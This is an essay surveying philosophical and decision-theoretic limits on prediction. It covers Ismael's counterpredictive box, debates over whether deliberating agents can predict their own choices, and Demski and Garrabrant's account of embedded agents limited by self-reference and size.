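A predictor that has to reveal its prediction can fail no matter how much time and computing power it has. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes a red light when given the prediction "green" and a green light when given "red". The box is easy to build and entirely deterministic, but any prediction the predictor gives it will be wrong.

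Ismael gives two reasons why this does not conflict with determinism. It seems to conflict because, if the past fixes what the box will do, a predictor that knew enough about the past should be able to predict it.

No predictor inside the world can know its total state. In Newtonian physics, no list of past events is enough to fix a future event, because something not on the list might interfere. We would also need to know that the list is complete, and we can't learn this by adding more events to it. Relativity also limits what we can know. Suppose we want to predict what a nearby box will do one minute from now. A flash of light 10 million kilometres away could reach the box in about 33 seconds, but no information about the flash can have reached us yet.

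The other reason is that the prediction helps cause what the box does. To predict the box, the predictor would first have to predict its own prediction, and any answer it gave would make the box do the opposite. But an outside observer who knows that the predictor will answer "green" can predict that the box will flash red.

The second reason explains much more about the box. Predicting a box with two lights normally takes only its wiring and its input, not the state of the universe, and a rare disturbance from far away makes little difference. The limit on knowing the total state applies to every future event, including those that no prediction affects, but it usually allows very good predictions. The box defeats even a predictor that knows everything relevant about it. Neither reason depends on nonstandard models, as Woodin's argument about determinism does. In a 2024 talk, *Laplace Meets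 Gödel*, Ismael extended to every physical theory the claim that no such predictor could exist in the world.

Ismael also considers questions a predictor can't get wrong. If we ask a machine "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays is correct. Ismael thinks decisions are similar. When you ask yourself what you will decide, any decision you make answers the question correctly, so you can choose the answer whose effects you prefer.

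The physicist Seth Lloyd has a different explanation of why we feel free, based on computing. He argues that, in general, we can't find out what we will decide faster than by going through the decision. Ismael finds this argument odd because even if you had a faster method, you could use its result to do the opposite.

### Predicting a choice while making it

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that we can't assign a probability to an action while we are deciding whether to take it. In Levi's phrase, "deliberation crowds out prediction". White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, illustrates their starting point with someone deciding whether to get out of bed. Suppose you think you will probably stay in bed, and you treat this as a reason to get up. If the reason convinces you, the prediction is no longer true, so the reason is gone. Treating the prediction as a reason to stay in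 bed makes no more sense, since you decide whether it comes true.

White accepts that such a probability has no place in making that choice, but this doesn't show that the probability can't exist. White also notes that the argument doesn't cover later choices. For example, if you predict that you will say something cruel once your mother answers the phone, that may be a good reason not to call.

James Joyce and Alan Hájek think we can assign probabilities to our own actions. Joyce argues that these probabilities do no harm because they don't affect the calculation of which action is best. Suppose you have a 90% chance of getting to work on time if you cycle and a 60% chance if you take the bus. If all you care about is being on time, cycling is better whether you think you are 10% or 95% likely to cycle.

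Certainty about its own actions causes an agent more trouble. A common way to calculate the chance of being on time if you cycle is to divide the probability that you cycle and are on time by the probability that you cycle. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that if you are certain you won't cycle, you are dividing zero by zero. In an agent that reasons by proof, the same kind of certainty produces spurious proofs.

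A little uncertainty makes the division possible, but the answer may still be bad. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, you almost always take the left path, and would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged your circuits. You expect the right path to turn out badly because the damage would make you insane, which would have many other bad effects. If this is why you always go left, you have made a mistake, because your expectation has nothing to do with the path itself.

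Occasional random actions can help here too, provided that the agent can't predict them. In a method similar to the chicken rule, the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do. But the result of an unpredictable action may be a poor guide to the result of doing the same thing reliably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can recognise a habitual thief but can't foresee a random theft. Stealing may therefore seem profitable when the guard tries it at random, although nobody would hire a guard who regularly steals.

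Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* defends a weaker claim than Levi's: we can't always predict what a free agent will do, even if the agent doesn't choose at random and we know everything about the agent and the situation. This claim covers predictions by other people too. In Askell's example, a machine predicts people with 99% accuracy. Bob does something if he learns that the machine gave it a probability below 50%, and otherwise doesn't do it. The machine predicts Bob well unless he sees its prediction. If he does, he behaves like the threshold program C, and every forecast is off by at least 0.5.

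The example shows that three things can't all occur together: a process that correctly predicts every process, a process that always defies the prediction it receives, and a situation in which the second uses the first. In the halting problem, we give up the perfect predictor. In stories about a time traveller who tries to kill their own grandfather, we usually conclude that the traveller must fail. In Bob's case, Askell is inclined to give up the perfect predictor, and doesn't think this should worry us much, because the prediction affects the event it is about.

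Bob is also an exception to Joyce's reply. If he enjoys defying predictions, a prediction of his choice gives him a good reason to choose differently. The value of each option then depends on how likely he is to take it, which makes that probability relevant to his decision.

In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that you can be certain of a choice and still have to make it. You predict what you will do based on evidence, but you decide what to do based on reasons for doing it. Suppose a friend who knows you very well tells you that you will decide to adopt a child. You are sure your friend is right, but you still have to decide, because you haven't yet come to see the reasons in the way your friend expects. As you work through the reasons, you may become even more confident that your friend was right.

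Hieronymi argues that you can still decide about a future that is already certain, because deciding only requires the future to depend on your decision. It can do so even if you are certain what you will decide. In Hieronymi's view, a problem arises when the prediction conflicts with your own judgement about what to do. For example, Professor Procrastinate has good reason to write a review but knows from experience that he won't. He should find a way to make himself write it, or turn it down.

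Hieronymi's example is a good reply to the claim that certainty makes a decision impossible. But it works only because you don't want to prove your friend wrong, and because you can still judge the option you expect to reject. People seem to judge such options easily. Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone who knows they will take $10 rather than $5 may think they would have to be blind to take the $5. They still see that taking it would leave them with less money. An agent that reasons by proof may lose the ability to judge the other option once it has proved what it will do.

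### Two limits on an agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two agents. Alexei plays a video game and can keep a complete model of the game in mind without thinking about himself. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she is trying to change. This causes two separate problems, because her model of the world has to include her and she is smaller than the world.

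Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem of self-reference with a map of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and then build the road so that the map is wrong. A larger map or a better survey won't help, because the road depends on the map.

Someone who can predict you can influence you by choosing which predictions to announce, if you go along with some of them. But how you would respond to each announcement determines which ones can be correct. If you would go along with "you will lend me $10" but defy "you will lend me $1,000", the predictor can truthfully announce only the first.

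The problem of size would exist even if nothing in the world reacted to Emmy's beliefs. Bayesian reasoning starts with a list of possible worlds and rules some out as evidence comes in. It usually assumes that the true world is on the list, but a small agent may have no room for an accurate, detailed model of even one world as large as its own. If the true world is missing, the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever or be badly calibrated. Even then, if the best hypothesis on the list starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the agent's predictions will never be more than about 10 bits worse in total than that hypothesis's.

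Demski and Garrabrant also say that an agent can't fit inside its own head. This is compatible with the recursion theorem, which lets a program obtain its complete text, because a program's text stays the same while its memory changes as it runs. Suppose an agent has 100 bits of memory and uses 60 of them for a model of its whole memory. The memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and the model has only 2⁶⁰, so the model can't distinguish them all. This argument only counts states, so it doesn't require any part of the agent to contradict a prediction.

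John Maynard Smith, reviewing Popper's *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, argued against Laplace that no calculator smaller than the universe could contain the information needed to predict it. His claim is too strong if the universe has a short description. As Demski and Garrabrant note, a small agent might know the true laws and the exact starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only roughly. It would then lack computing power rather than information.

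The two limits call for different remedies:

| Change | Limit of size | Limit of self-reference |
|---|---|---|
| Give the predictor more memory and time | helps | doesn't help if the predicted system still receives the prediction |
| Use a less detailed model | helps | doesn't help if the system defies the less detailed prediction too |
| Keep the prediction from the predicted system | doesn't help | helps |
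| Make the predicted system less contrary | doesn't help | helps |

D faces only the limit of self-reference. It already has its own text and unlimited memory, so more information or memory would not help. Someone forecasting the tides faces, in practice, only the limit of size, because forecasts don't affect the tides.

Emmy faces both problems, and solving one can leave the other unsolved. Reflective oracles let agents predict each other without contradiction, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that these agents still need unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Emmy has to reason about herself without either advantage.
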